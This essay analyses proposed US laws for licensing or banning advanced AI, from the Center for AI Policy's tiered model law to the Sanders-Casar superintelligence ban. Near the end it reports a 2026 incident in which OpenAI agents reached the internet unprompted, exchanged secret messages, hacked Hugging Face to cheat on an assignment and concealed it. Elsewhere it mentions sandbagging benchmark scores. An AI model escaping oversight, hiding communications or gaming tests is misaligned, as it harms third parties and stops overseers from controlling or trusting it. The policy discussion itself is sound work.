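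The bill would do little to guard against misalignment, although Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment". A test of hacking ability would address both to some extent, because it would flag a model that can break into computers, whether a criminal directs it or it acts alone. But the test would measure only what the model can do. Two models with equal hacking skill would get the same result even if one tended to attack systems nobody had told it to touch. The baseline has the same limitation, since it concerns how much more a person could do with the model's help.

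MIRI got part of what it wanted on outside audits. The developer would run the test, but government reviewers could assess it if they chose to open a review. The red-teaming standards would apply during training, as MIRI had asked, but only for the listed risks.

The narrow scope is defensible because a power to ban products, backed by prison sentences, is easier to justify if it rests on dangers that officials can define and test. MIRI acknowledged that autonomy is much harder to evaluate than misuse, because testers have to establish everything a model can do, and that developers may need significant new research before they can show they understand and control their models. MIRI concluded, however, that this research should come before further advances in capability. A middle course, close to the one Blumenthal and Hawley took in 2025, would have let the office require tests for loss of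 control but not ban a model over the results.

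## The Center for AI Policy's four-tier model law

The Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 eight months before the Romney bill. It is a model law, a complete text that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will introduce some or all of it. The draft has four tiers, separate permits for four activities and a new agency that could refuse a permit because an AI system might survive and spread on its own. The Romney bill would have stopped officials from requiring tests for loss of control.

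The Center for AI Policy announced the model law on April 9, 2024, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the draft section by section and judged it thoughtful but flawed. Most of the details below come from his review.

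The draft first appeared a month before the announcement, alongside an action plan from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had hired to study the risks of advanced AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the law as the counterpart of the plan's fourth "line of effort", which called for a regulator and liability rules. The group praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories, but did not endorse everything in the 284-page plan. Gladstone also proposed tiers, based on computing power. Developers would need permission to train a model above one threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The Center for AI Policy's tiers also start with computing power, but the upper ones depend on what a system can do.

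### What puts a system in each tier

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, any system below 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
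| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would decide within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The compute figures cover only the final training run, so a developer that built a new model on top of an old one might argue that its final run was small. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill has the same gap.

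A system enters the high tier if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is among the most capable systems in existence. The draft's examples of such risks include faster development of bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous agents. The Center included the second criterion because it considered the threats from the most capable systems important and "not yet fully understood". The leading developers would therefore always need permits for their best models, even if no test had found anything dangerous. Read literally, the draft would remove a model that qualified only because it was near the frontier once others had overtaken it.

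Developers need a test that is easier to apply during training than these definitions, so the draft also lists benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A medium-concern system that scores 80 percent on any of them becomes a high-concern system.

The benchmark rule could catch a model that used little compute but was dangerous because of better algorithms, provided the benchmark was a good test of danger. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the European Union's AI rules target, and an American regulator would have had much the same tests to choose from. One model might score 80 percent on a biology exam because it has absorbed the textbooks, while another scores 70 percent but can guide a novice through the laboratory step where novices usually fail.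 The definition of high concern would still cover the second model, but someone would have to recognize what it could do.

### One model's way up the ladder

A company that plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations on rented computers is in the medium tier before training starts, so it must register a plan. The plan states who is responsible, the maximum compute, the system's purpose and where it will be trained, including any cloud service. It must also give the system's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found strange because the model does not exist yet. The company does not have to wait for approval at this point.

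The company then tests the model each month. If the model reaches 82 percent on a listed benchmark in the third month, the company must stop training and report the result. It cannot resume without a permit.

Monthly tests suit slow training runs, but a fast run could finish before the first test. A data center performing 10^20 operations per second would complete a run of about 5 × 10^24 operations in about fourteen hours. Requiring a test after every fixed amount of compute would have closed this gap. The gap matters less for companies that expect to match the frontier, since they would need a training permit from the start.

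Each of the four permits is narrow, and a developer that changes its plans must apply again:

| Permit | What it covers | What officials would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of equipment | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features the developer declared | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop, a plan for surprises, a compute budget, protection against the model's escape |
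| Weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of who the customers are, protection against theft, access only for permit holders, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Alignment, traceability, monitoring and shutdown, and the risks described below |

A company would need separate permissions to train a model and to hold its weights, even if it never sold access. The model law would therefore cover internal use, which neither Senate bill would let the government forbid.

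The draft would require a great deal of paperwork, and it does not make clear which changes to a model require a new permit. Mowshowitz used Google's Gemini to help him read the text. In its tentative interpretation, a new button for clearing the chat history might be a "feature" that requires a new training permit, while an improvement in speed or efficiency might not. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the efficiency gain matters more for safety. A permit for "a specific set of users" poses a similar problem because a popular product gains users every day, although it could usefully let a developer ask for a research-only release on easier terms.

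### The fast track

The draft offers a form of less than two pages, meant to spare harmless products. Its intended users include makers of self-driving cars, fraud detectors, search engines, recommendation engines, image generators, and tools that forecast the weather or locate mineral deposits.

Critics and supporters disagree about what this provision covers. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the law explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz's reading does not fully support either account. Weather forecasting is on the list for the short form, which is still an application, though a lighter one. A forecasting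 model below 10^24 operations would need no form.

Mowshowitz and Jules Robins both questioned whether a narrow purpose makes a system safe. Mowshowitz thought that eligibility should depend on what a system can do, and doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request and liked it, worried about powerful models intended for narrow tasks. A developer who wants to predict supply and demand very well may train a system that models most of the world, and could truthfully describe it as an economic forecasting tool. A company that adapts an existing model to recommend films is a much better candidate for a two-page application and a quick decision.

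### How officials would score an application

The draft leaves it to the administrator to write rules on how to score each kind of application and what score earns a permit, and to update them at least once a year. Officials could require outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into the developer's systems), limits on compute or watermarks on the AI system's output. They could also make a developer buy insurance. If they left any of the listed precautions out of the requirements, they would have to explain why.

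Some factors would count toward every permit, including the developer's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents. Others are whether the developer has shown that it can forecast capabilities, and whether it has the resources, ability, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. The forecasting factor is hard to satisfy. Anderljung and colleagues had argued in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, so an honest applicant could have offered little more than a rough estimate and a promise to stop if the estimate proved wrong.

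For a deployment permit, officials would consider:

- evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend under plausible conditions;
- a plan for tracing the system's use;
- a plan to prevent use and copying in countries without adequate AI safety laws;
- a plan to keep later changes, such as fine-tuning or plug-ins, from making the system more dangerous;
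- a plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary;
- the danger that the system could speed up AI research, or survive, replicate or spread by itself;
- the danger of direct catastrophe, for example through bioweapons or hacking.

This covers much more than the Romney bill's evaluation, and it is much harder to grade. A panel can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice with a toxin, but there was no accepted test of robust alignment in 2024. The draft also does not say how many points for cybersecurity would make up for weak alignment. Mowshowitz considered the lists a great start but disliked adding up the points, and wanted more of the items to be outright requirements. Under a points system, a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and an applicant with excellent paperwork might make up for a failing that should have disqualified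 it.

### Judges, appeals and penalties

Three judges, drawn at random for each application, would have 60 days to decide, with technical help from private evaluators. The draft calls the judges "AI Judges", but they would be people appointed by the administrator. They could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the staff to meet the deadline.

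A company could apply for the hardware, training and weights permits at the same time, but it could not apply for the deployment permit until training ended, because that permit covers the final version of the model. Two 60-day rounds of review would take four months in total, even if every panel approved the company's application the first time.

A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this backwards. Criminal courts give the accused several chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person, but the worst error here is approving a dangerous model, and the developer gets another chance after each refusal. His point is fair, but according to Robins, the draft also gives a second official inside the agency legal standing to challenge an administrator who is not cautious enough.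 Robins feared that confidentiality rules would hinder this official.

Random selection makes it harder for an applicant to find a friendly panel or for the administrator to assign a hostile one, though the administrator would still have chosen the whole pool. It also means that two panels might treat the same safety plan differently. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *RTFB* wanted technical experts to decide and judges only to make sure the process was fair.

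The most serious offenses would carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They include training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and defying an emergency order. Lesser crimes would carry six months to a year. Oddly, these include using or improving a frontier system without ever having applied, so a developer that expected a refusal would face a lighter penalty if it never applied. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny is also a lesser crime. Mowshowitz argued that it should be a felony, and he is surely right, because the entire medium tier depends on honest scores.

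The draft would also make developers strictly liable in civil lawsuits, except in cases of genuine error, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Several companies that contributed to the same harm could each owe the full amount. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment.

### The tier with no definition

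The draft leaves most of the details of its highest tier to the agency, just as several developers have left the upper levels of their own policies for later. The agency would have a year to define an "extremely high-concern" system and another eighteen months to write the rules for deploying one. The draft does list what the agency should consider: whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether it is mathematically proven to be robustly aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate autonomously or accelerate science enough to threaten national security.

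No developer could have supplied such a proof for a large language model in 2024, and a system that could not do any of the dangerous things on the list would hardly belong in the tier. Mowshowitz concluded that the top tier was a formal way of forbidding deployment until science improved. He did not object to that, but he wanted at least a provisional definition, because an agency could set the threshold far too high or far too low. The delay could also leave the agency with a definition but no deployment rules for up to eighteen months. Presumably the permits for high-concern systems would apply in the meantime, and a panel could refuse one.

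### Would insiders get the permits?

The factor that most worried Mowshowitz was reputation. A developer could meet every technical requirement and still lose because officials did not trust it, or because it had annoyed the administration. He imagined the agency denying a permit to Elon Musk or shutting out newcomers, who by definition have no record to show. Chilson made a similar complaint in Reason, where he wrote that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions. He added that it would live on its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose them and make it less dependent on Congress for money. (Will Duffield of the Cato Institute had a constitutional objection as well, and called the permits a prior restraint.)

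The draft included safeguards against regulatory capture. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The draft would exempt research projects, fast-track applicants and open-source developers from fees, and give small businesses some support. The agency could pay up to 150 percent of normal federal base pay in many posts, which might help it hire people able to challenge a laboratory's engineers. Mowshowitz worried that the conflict rules might be too harsh. In 2024, many of the people who knew how to evaluate a frontier model had recently worked for a company that made such models.

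None of this removes the discretion, and he doubted that any drafter could. A developer with good lawyers can satisfy a fixed checklist while defeating its purpose. Officials can prevent this only if they may consider whether the developer is acting in good faith, but that power also lets them play favorites. A regulator that cannot use judgment needs stricter rules for everyone. The draft could have limited the damage by requiring panels to explain each refusal in terms of a specific risk. Instead, it requires officials to explain why they left out a precaution, which pushes them to demand more precautions.

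### A low threshold that is easier to tighten than to loosen

Mowshowitz thought the threshold for medium concern, 10^24 operations, was too low. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach it, and some home computers can run a model of that size. The threshold in both Senate bills is a hundred times higher. The European Union set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, ten times the medium-concern threshold, and according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, even this may cover hundreds of models within a few years.

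The medium tier requires no permit. Developers must file a report and test the model monthly, and a company that can pay for 10^24 operations can also pay for that. A low threshold also makes it possible for the benchmarks to catch a small but capable model. But hundreds of developers would send reports to a new agency that also has to decide on permits, and each developer would risk having to halt a training run because of a test score.

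In principle the agency could raise the threshold, because the draft lets the administrator update the technical definitions. The Center for AI Policy had urged this in its comments on the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, while both Senate bills leave such changes to Congress. The power is lopsided, however, because each year by September 1 the administrator would have to check that the high-concern thresholds were still adequate and fix any that were not, but would have no matching duty to remove a threshold that had become unnecessary. A commenter on *RTFB* described the rulemaking section as a one-way ratchet, under which the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would need formal findings to make them easier to get.

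Other clauses would make it hard for Congress or the courts to undo a strict rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major federal rule normally cannot take effect for 60 days while Congress considers it. If Congress strikes a rule down, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same". The model law would let the administrator skip the wait when delay would leave a major security risk in place. It would also treat a rule as new if one important threshold or penalty had changed by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule that lowered the medium-concern line to 10^23 operations, the agency could issue another that set it at 1.2 × 10^23. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed. A court could not weaken a stricter rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the administrator had exceeded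 the law.

The Center for AI Policy evidently feared that Congress and the courts would be too slow. But frontier models soon become ordinary, and an agency that can tighten its rules quickly but loosen them only slowly would probably end up regulating many ordinary models. The Center could have included an equal duty to remove outdated limits without giving up much.

### Open-weight models

The conflict between permits and open-weight release is greatest in the deployment list. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot trace who uses it, keep it out of particular countries, stop others from modifying it or shut it down. It also cannot show that the model will stay aligned, because anyone can train the safeguards away. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations (the list above combines two of them) and concluded that an open-weight model would fail five. The weights permit is another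 obstacle because it rewards developers for limiting access to people who hold permits of their own, while a public download gives access to anyone.

The draft does not forbid open release, but tells officials to weigh the danger that they could not withdraw a harmful model against the benefits of open and collaborative development, and to make no automatic decisions. Chilson read the law as requiring open-source projects to verify and track every user and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, and pointed to the fee exemption and the instruction to treat open projects fairly. But the exemption does not help a developer who cannot meet the permit conditions, and fair consideration under these criteria would usually end in a refusal.

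Mowshowitz accepted that result. In his view, almost any sensible test for a high-concern system would exclude open weights, and the draft should have said so. People who think frontier models pose little catastrophic risk can reasonably reject the whole scheme for the same reason. Under the draft's compromise, three randomly chosen judges would have to settle a dispute that the text avoids.

The conflict arises only for high-concern systems. A developer could publish a low-concern model without telling anyone, and a medium-concern one after registering it and running the monthly tests.

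### Emergency powers

If the President declared an AI emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium on frontier AI. The declaration would last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. According to Chilson, the administrator could also destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from buildings and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

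He added that the administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe answered that these powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval. If so, the administrator could still shut down the industry alone for two months.

Mowshowitz defended the emergency power by asking what should happen instead. If a President believed that a system was about to cause a catastrophe, few people would want him to wait for Congress to pass a law, and he would probably act whether or not a statute allowed it. A statute at least sets a time limit and names the permitted measures. This is a good argument for some emergency power, but a weaker one for this version, which also lets the administrator take any other action consistent with the statute that the administrator deems necessary against an imminent major risk. It also doesn't explain why the administrator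 needs to act alone for two months, when a President can sign a declaration in a day.

Supporters of strict regulation also had concerns. Robins noted new research on training large models across scattered computers, which could defeat a scheme that monitors large collections of chips. A commenter on *RTFB* objected that the bill had no plan for diplomacy, so a system too dangerous to train in America might be trained abroad instead. Another counted at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law and thought that so many untested provisions would give the law too many ways to fail. An experienced political operative whom Mowshowitz consulted called the draft "a very good v1" but considered a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have staff, procedures and enforcement powers.

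### The 2025 revision

The Center for AI Policy also proposed smaller measures to Congress. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (July 2024) acknowledged a difficult year for legislation and called for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. In April 2025 the group rewrote the model law as the Responsible AI Act. In a fundraising appeal shortly afterwards, Green-Lowe described the new version as more "Republican-friendly", with a larger role for private auditors and a smaller one for bureaucrats and administrative law.

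The Responsible AI Act keeps the deployment permit. Before release, a developer would hire independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). It could also block the release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. The act would therefore create a full licensing system, even though private firms would do most of the inspecting.

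The tiers, however, seem to be gone. The group's summary describes developers as either covered or exempt, and exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training or that builds narrow AI with limited applications. This high threshold addresses the complaint that the 2024 law would burden small companies, but it gives up that law's best feature, the ability to catch a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. A company that spent $200 million training a system able to design a pathogen would have no obligations to the office, regardless of the system's benchmark scores. As chips become cheaper, $1 billion also buys more compute, so ever larger training runs would escape the law unless someone lowered the figure. The administrator would at least have broad power to update the law's technical thresholds as algorithms improved.

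The revision also moved the main checkpoint from training to deployment. The 2024 law would have required permission to train a model and to hold its weights, while Green-Lowe described the new office as having the power to block deployment. Large data centers would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were, which would make theft harder, but a developer's internal use of a dangerous model would get less scrutiny than under the 2024 law. Green-Lowe expected the revised law to catch accidental flaws and half-finished products over the next few years, but said it could not permanently stop companies from deploying superintelligence.

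He argued that requiring audits would give outside evaluators more bargaining power. Some developers already hired evaluators, but often gave them too little time and a preview version that lacked some of the final product's abilities. An evaluator that complained could lose the client. If a company could not release its model without a convincing audit, it would have to give the auditors proper access and take their concerns seriously. The government could also manage with a smaller staff, since it would check audits rather than test every model itself.

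The developer would still choose and presumably pay its auditor, an arrangement that Guha and colleagues warned could produce rubber stamps. The federal veto guards against this only if the office can recognize a bad audit, so the office would need people nearly as skilled as the auditors. Green-Lowe wanted special hiring powers for that reason. The supply of auditors was another weak point, because compulsory audits would create demand at once and good auditors would take longer to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that AI has developed faster than the institutions that would ensure it works safely and as advertised.

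Other parts of the law became narrower. Private groups could sue only over an AI disaster that had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The 2024 draft would have made it a crime to trade or transport even one covered chip without the right form, as Chilson had complained. The new version would require reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. The emergency powers remained, with compensation for innocent parties.

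The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate with the revised model law and invited congressional offices to split off any piece they liked. *Model Legislation* (2025) called the package ambitious by Congress's standards and close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. This was the group's last version because it later ran out of money and stopped most of its work.

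## Proposals that end in a prohibition

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft left its "extremely high concern" tier undefined. Three other proposals explicitly bar any developer from getting a license above a certain threshold, at least until the law or the science changes. All three aim to prevent superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but they set the threshold at different levels and measure it in different ways.

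### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, would turn the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from the companies it regulates could pay for it. It would issue three licenses:

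| License | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that becomes too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | A declaration of the purposes and sectors the product will serve |

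ControlAI calls this a "three-tiered" system, but each license covers a type of activity rather than a level of danger. A company that trained a model in its own data center and sold products built on it would need all three licenses, regardless of how dangerous the model was. Microsoft's "multitiered" proposal of 2023 had a similar structure. ControlAI's scheme also has three levels based on danger, though the brief doesn't number them. Models below the thresholds need no license, models above them need one, and certain capabilities are banned in models of any size.

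The compute license would apply to small facilities. A data center running at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need more than three years (10^8 seconds) to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training license. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips could theoretically reach that speed, so some universities would need a license. The low threshold would also make it harder to evade the training license by splitting a run among unlicensed sites. To finish in twelve days, a developer would have to coordinate about a hundred sites just under the threshold, which would be difficult.

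The application license addresses a different kind of evasion. ControlAI worried that a company might build a dangerous general-purpose model and then seek approval for one narrow use. A very large number of businesses would need to apply, since so many build products on other companies' models. The regulator would automatically approve an application that closely resembled an existing license and added no significant capability, which would reduce its workload if officials could recognize such cases quickly.

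Four prohibitions would apply even to models below the compute thresholds:

- AI must not surpass human intelligence "in general tasks".
- Developers may not build or deploy "unbounded" systems, apparently those without a robust safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use).
- AI must not escape its designated environment. It also must not reach outside systems or networks to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even with authorization.
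- AI should not improve or develop other AI systems.

The second rule contains a stray negative, so read literally it permits only systems for which nobody can make a safety case, which ControlAI plainly did not intend. The third rule works more like a discretionary power than a ban, because AI agents constantly use outside websites and software, and the regulator would have to decide how much of this use to allow.

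The fourth rule is the hardest to defend because, as written, it would outlaw ordinary work at every major AI laboratory. Developers routinely use one model to write training examples for another, grade its answers or debug the code that trains it. Elsewhere in the brief, ControlAI describes the target as "autonomous self-improvement", which might cover only research that AI conducts without people.

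Under ControlAI's proposal, a board of experts would define the thresholds and the capabilities that matter, and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. This would give the regulator flexibility that neither Senate bill allowed. A later board could also change where the prohibitions apply, so the ban on the top tier would depend on the board's continued support.

### Aguirre's three properties

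Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality and intelligence. Its risk tiers combine these properties with compute. "Human-level AI" is a poor legal category by comparison, because people differ and a model may be far better than any of them at one task and worse than a child at another.

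Many systems have only one or two of the properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can outdo any biologist at that task, but it does nothing else and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts independently but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general, though it has little autonomy until someone gives it tools and a long task. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that nobody should build a system with high levels of all three properties until they can guarantee that it is secure. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" in the meantime.

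Developers could still build capable products below the threshold for prohibition, such as an advanced system for chemistry or a general assistant that acts only on a person's instructions. However, autonomy is a weak barrier because it is easy to add. Anyone with a model's weights can write a program that feeds the model its own output, connects it to other software and lets it run for hours. The model could therefore move up a tier without further training, long after officials had classified it.

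Adding new software to a model doesn't change its training compute. Aguirre proposes four measures against uncontrolled AGI, one of which is standardized tracking and verification of the computing power that AI uses.

Aguirre's condition for opening the top tier, a guarantee of security, is severe. Aviation regulators require only evidence that the risk of a crash is very low. If a guarantee means something like the mathematical proof in the Center for AI Policy's draft, Aguirre's top tier would be just as closed, though it would at least have a stated condition for reopening.

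### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Despite its name, the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) includes a licensing system:

| System | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, with no banned trait | No pause and no license |
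| "Advanced" AI, trained on 10^25 FLOP or more | An immediate pause, then a license |
| Any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Banned |
| Superintelligence | Permanently banned |

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would license both companies and models. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

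As Stan described it, the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That is an odd trigger, because few agencies ever fill all their posts. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave some posts empty, while one who opposed the law could hire quickly and write lenient rules.

In the version that Stan reported, a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold for the first criterion, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A good chatbot might have met that test already. The change to "exceed" helps, but it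 doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, a problem that *Keep the Future Human* raises about "human-level" AI. A model could do better than the average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than a specialist at each of them.

The precursor ban matters more in practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

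- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Because the ban depends on traits rather than compute, it would apparently apply to small models too, including the cheap but dangerous kind that the Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision would not have covered.

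People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill. Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forcibly dissolved, a punishment known as the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That may be a sensible standard, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. A developer would have a defense if its model acquired a banned trait without warning, but not if it trained a larger version of a model already known to have the trait.

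A developer that discovers a banned trait after training has a harder problem, because possession is also illegal. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would need a clear period to report a discovery and fix or delete the model without risking prosecution. Otherwise some would avoid testing for the banned traits, although a prosecutor might call that reckless as well.

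### Why refuse to offer a license?

A license is useful when applicants can meet its conditions and officials can verify that they have. Supporters of a closed tier argue that neither is possible for superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out that the leaders of the major AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If a company can't tell what its current agents are doing, its safety plan for a much more capable system deserves little trust.

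A regulator could reach the same result as a ban by offering a license and refusing every applicant, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will bring lawyers, impressive test results and warnings about foreign rivals. Officials might refuse nine applications and wrongly approve the tenth. Under a statutory ban, the company knows before it spends the money that the model is prohibited, and only Congress can lift the ban. People who worry about regulatory capture therefore have some reason to prefer a ban to a license.

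Sanders and Casar also argued that they were holding companies to their own commitments. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said that they would stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards, but the sponsors said that none had taken meaningful steps to honor this. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Some employees agreed, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) for prohibition now rather than after another warning shot.

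The argument for prohibition is strongest for systems that could overpower their developers, because nobody could correct a mistaken approval. It is much weaker for their precursors. A model that can hack computers is dangerous on the open internet, but a company might use it safely on an isolated network to find flaws in its own software. Researchers also train small models to deceive so they can study how to detect deception. A ban on possession would stop that work unless the law exempted it, and the work might eventually help show that a more capable system was safe.

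A permanent ban also gives developers no standard to work toward. By contrast, in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a series of capability limits that developers could pass once they had adequate safeguards. Congress could repeal the ban, but it acts slowly and would have to decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.

### Would the ban catch today's models?

By the sponsors' own account, current models already have two of the banned traits. The magazine Reason noted that the sponsors' September announcement described these models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A model that automates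 research meets the definition at any speed, though it is debatable whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research.

The July incident is also evidence of two banned traits, hacking and deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

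The bill's licensing tier could therefore be nearly empty. A model trained on more than 10^25 operations would qualify for a charter only if it had none of the banned traits, and the most capable models of 2026 appear to have several. Companies could apply with older or more specialized models, or try to remove the traits. Removal is hard to verify because a model trained to refuse a task may still be able to do it.

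Reason also objected that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they had done. Every license works that way, so the bill's vagueness is a more serious problem. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on whatever might lead to human extinction is legally insufficient, and that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The Sanders-Casar bill moves toward this by listing traits, but they are much less concrete than a stockpile of enriched uranium. One trait is the ability to deceive humans. Even a poker program that bluffs can do that, so a court would have to read the trait narrowly. The post also calls for strict liability, which would be fair only if companies could tell in advance what was banned, as they could with a compute threshold.

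The sponsors have partly accepted the first objection. Casar said models were already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", so he may regard a ban on some of them as a benefit. He also said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped the technology would produce medical breakthroughs. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would still have to distinguish models that help researchers from models that replace them.

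### Other countries

An American ban would not bind a Chinese company. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The sponsors' bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and their summary adds export controls and coordination with allies. Roll Call reported that Sanders urged Trump to seek limits with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had already called for an enforceable deal between the two presidents. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

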